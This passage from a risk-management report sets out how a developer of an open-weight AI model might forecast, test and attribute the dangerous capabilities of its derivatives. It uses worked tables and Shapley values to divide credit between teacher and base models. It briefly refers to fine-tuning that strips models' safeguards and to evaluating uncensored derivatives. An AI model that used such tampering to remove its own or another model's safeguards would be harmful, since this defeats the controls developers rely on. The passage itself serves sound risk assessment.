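Family trees can also help predict test results. Horwitz and colleagues took about 17,500 models related to Mistral 7B, of which only 300 had a score on a truthfulness test, and estimated each missing score by averaging those of the model's nearest relatives. They report that this worked surprisingly well, but the method can't find exceptional derivatives, because an average can't be higher than the highest score in it. An assessor could use such estimates to describe a family, but not to decide that a fine-tune with unusual training data is safe.

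### A procedure for the assessment

Few developers report tests of modified versions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* looked at the most downloaded 2025 language model from each of ten leading developers, and only OpenAI had reported such tests, for gpt-oss. None of the ten mentioned methods for tracing derivatives. Some may have done work that they didn't publish.

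Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose alternative practices and found that, of 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of those they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour when people can modify it.

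This procedure combines these sources with the evidence on each kind of derivative, and is not an accepted standard. The developer forecasts which derivatives people will make, tests how dangerous they could become, and separately estimates how many people they will reach. It then subtracts what people could have done with a substitute, and reports a range along with the events that would make it reassess.

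#### Forecasting the derivatives

When forecasting how many derivatives a new model will have, a developer's best guide is usually its own previous model at the same age. If model A had 300 declared derivatives six months after its release and 1,000 after two years, the forecast for model B's first six months should start from 300. The developer should break that number down by type, because 200 compressed copies and 100 fine-tunes have different effects from 100 compressed copies and 200 fine-tunes.

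The developer then has to correct for missing records. It could take a random sample of models with A's architecture and no declared parent, and compare their weights with A's. If it estimates from this sample that 200 undeclared models also descended from A in its first six months, the starting point becomes 500. Distilled students need a separate estimate because neither declared records nor weight comparisons reliably reveal them.

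Conditions may also have changed since A came out. Production of original uncensored models nearly quadrupled in 10a Labs' data, so a forecast based on an older family could be several times too low. 10a Labs found that a small set of model families accounts for a disproportionate share of downstream use. The average family is therefore a poor guide to a popular one, and the developer should forecast for both modest and very high uptake. A company with no earlier open model can base its forecast on a competitor's model of similar size, ability and licence.

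#### Testing the ceiling

The forecast shows what kinds of modification to expect, but not how capable the best modified model will be. To find that out, the developer has to modify the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists many changes that a worst-case analysis should cover, including fine-tuning, quantization, merging, distillation and pruning (deleting some of a model's parameters).

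Testing every combination of modifications is impossible. Fine-tuning, compression, merging and distillation alone can be applied in 64 different sequences, even if each is used at most once, and each method has many settings. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers don't yet know which tests are redundant, and that most research on deliberate tampering has focused on fine-tuning.

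A practical approach is to build and test the derivatives that people are most likely to make. The developer first tunes its model for each dangerous task, then compresses the best version and tests how much of its ability remains when it runs on a home computer. It also merges the tuned model with the strongest available related models, if any, and distils it into a popular small model. If one method works surprisingly well, the developer can combine it with another.

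The tests should give the model search tools and relevant documents. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, which the framework describes as one of the most durable defences. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites an experiment in which a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. A test without documents would have underestimated what people could do with that model.

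The developer also can't assume that tuning will add as much to a new model as it did to the previous one. The framework cites evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. If B is much larger than A, A's results could lead the developer to underestimate B's risk.

#### Estimating reach

Reach needs its own estimate because the most capable derivative may not be the most popular. Suppose that people use three versions of A:

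| Version of A | Score on the dangerous task | People who use it |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 40 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit copy | 39 | 150,000 |
| Best fine-tune | 46 | 500 |

Only 500 people have a model that scores 46, but combining the highest score with the total number of users would suggest that 170,500 do. The 500 could rise quickly if someone compressed the fine-tune and put it in a popular application, so the developer should also estimate how likely that is.

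Most users have no harmful purpose, so the assessment must also estimate how many are potential attackers. Direct evidence will be scarce, so the framework suggests indirect signals, such as abuse of comparable closed models, monitoring of derivatives on public sites, and incident reports that companies share with each other.

#### Subtracting the substitute

People would have made some of the same derivatives from other models, so the developer has to subtract what they could have made using the best substitute. Suppose that without A, the best open model would have scored 37 as published, and its best public derivative 41.

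| Stage | With A | Without A | A's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Best public derivative | 46 | 41 | 5 |

Comparing only the published models shows A adding 3 points, rather than the 5 it adds through derivatives, because fine-tuning improved A by 6 points but would have improved the substitute by only 4. A developer could also overstate the difference as 9 points by subtracting the unmodified substitute's 37 from fine-tuned A's 46, which assumes that people would have fine-tuned A but not the substitute. The same subtraction applies to reach, since some users of A could have run the substitute instead.

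#### Reporting a range and reassessing

Before A's release, its developer wouldn't have known how any derivative would score. It might have expected A's best public derivative to score between 44 and 48, and the substitute's between 40 and 42. A would then add between 2 points (44 − 42) and 8 points (48 − 40).

Those extremes assume that the developer is wrong about the two models in opposite directions. If the main uncertainty is how good fine-tuning methods will become, better methods would raise both scores, and the likely range would narrow to between 4 points (44 − 40) and 6 points (48 − 42). The developer should explain which uncertainties affect both models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that risk estimates are more uncertain for open models than for models behind an API, and that developers should show this uncertainty when they report the estimates.

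The framework also tells developers to test again after a material change to the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. These are all changes that the developer makes. An assessment that includes derivatives also needs triggers for what other people do, such as:

- a public derivative scores above the ceiling that the developer found;
- a compressed copy runs on hardware that the original estimate excluded;
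- the number of derivatives passes the top of the forecast;
- someone releases a new teacher or relative that could make the model's derivatives much stronger;
- investigators link a derivative to a serious incident.

The developer should set these triggers before release, when it has less reason to explain away bad news. If a trigger occurs, the developer can warn defenders, ask hosting sites to remove particular derivatives and change its plans for the next release.

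### Dividing a student between two parents

A distilled student's ability can come from both its teacher and the base model it started from. Suppose someone distils an open teacher, T, into an open base, Q, and the student scores 46. The developers of T and Q each want to know how much their own release contributed to that score.

The answer depends on what people could have made without T, Q or both. With T but not Q, they would have distilled T into another base and reached 45. With Q but not T, they would have used a weaker teacher and reached 41. With neither, they would have reached 39.

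The obvious method, removing each model in turn, leaves 1 point of the increase unassigned. Together, T and Q raised the score by 7 points, from 39 to 46. Without T, the score falls to 41, so T gets 5 points. Without Q, it falls to 45, so Q gets 1.

The missing point arises because T and Q partly substitute for each other. Q adds 2 points when T isn't available (41 − 39), but only 1 when it is. Removing one model at a time never counts the extra point, because the other model is still available.

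Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the full 7 among the models. The assessor adds the models one at a time, records how much each increases the total, and averages each model's contribution over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Added by T | Added by Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, then Q | 45 − 39 = 6 | 46 − 45 = 1 | 7 |
| Q, then T | 46 − 41 = 5 | 41 − 39 = 2 | 7 |
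| Average (Shapley value) | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 |

For two models, the formula for T's share is

½ × (score with T alone − score with neither) + ½ × (score with both − score with Q alone).

The two methods can differ much more than this. If the student needed both T and Q, and the score stayed at 39 if either was missing, removing each in turn would credit each model with the full 7 points. The total would be 14, twice the actual increase. Shapley values would credit each model with 3.5 points.

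The relevant figure for a release decision is the increase in score the release would cause, not the Shapley value. If Q is already public, releasing T would raise the score from 41 to 46, so the figure is 5. T's developer can't reduce it by pointing out that Q also contributed. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for example if several developers want to split the cost of monitoring a family of students or if a researcher wants to add up contributions without double counting.

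Crediting each release with what it added when it came out also produces shares that add up to 7. Qwen2.5 was available before DeepSeek distilled R1 into it, so in a similar case Q would get 2 points and T 5. However, a developer's share then depends partly on whether it published before or after the other. Shapley values remove this effect by giving both orders equal weight, although only one of them happened.

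Either calculation requires scores for student models that may not exist. An assessor can estimate these scores by distilling T into the next-best base, the next-best teacher into Q, and the next-best teacher into the next-best base. The results still depend on a guess about which substitutes people would have chosen.

The work grows quickly with the number of parents. A merge of ten fine-tunes has 1,024 possible combinations of parents, including the one with none. Testing all of them could be expensive, and an assessor can't begin without knowing which fine-tunes went into the merge. *Witness Overlap* doesn't identify them, so this kind of division is realistic only when the merge's creator lists them.

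### Why benchmark points are not units of harm

All these calculations divide a test score, which is only one input to marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as an increase in risk to society. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers capability alongside who might misuse a model, where people deploy it and how well society can withstand the harm.

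Dividing harm instead of points can change the result completely. Suppose there would be 10 serious break-ins a year without a sufficiently capable student, and 40 with one. The table compares the results if attackers need a student that scores at least 46 and if 44 is enough.

| Models available | Student's score | Break-ins if attackers need 46 | Break-ins if attackers need 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
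| T and Q | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| T only | 45 | 10 | 40 |
| Q only | 41 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 39 | 10 | 10 |

If attackers need a score of 46, the 30 additional break-ins happen only when both models are available, so T and Q each have a Shapley value of 15. If they need 44, T alone is enough, so T's value is 30 and Q's is zero. The scores are the same in both cases, so when the shares are calculated in points, T's is 5.5 and Q's is 1.5 either way.

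Real attacks rarely have such a sharp cutoff, and nobody knows exactly how the number of break-ins would change with the score. The developer should still use several plausible relationships between score and harm to estimate the harm from each combination of models before dividing it. If the shares vary widely across those relationships, as they do here, the developer should report the scores and not divide the harm.
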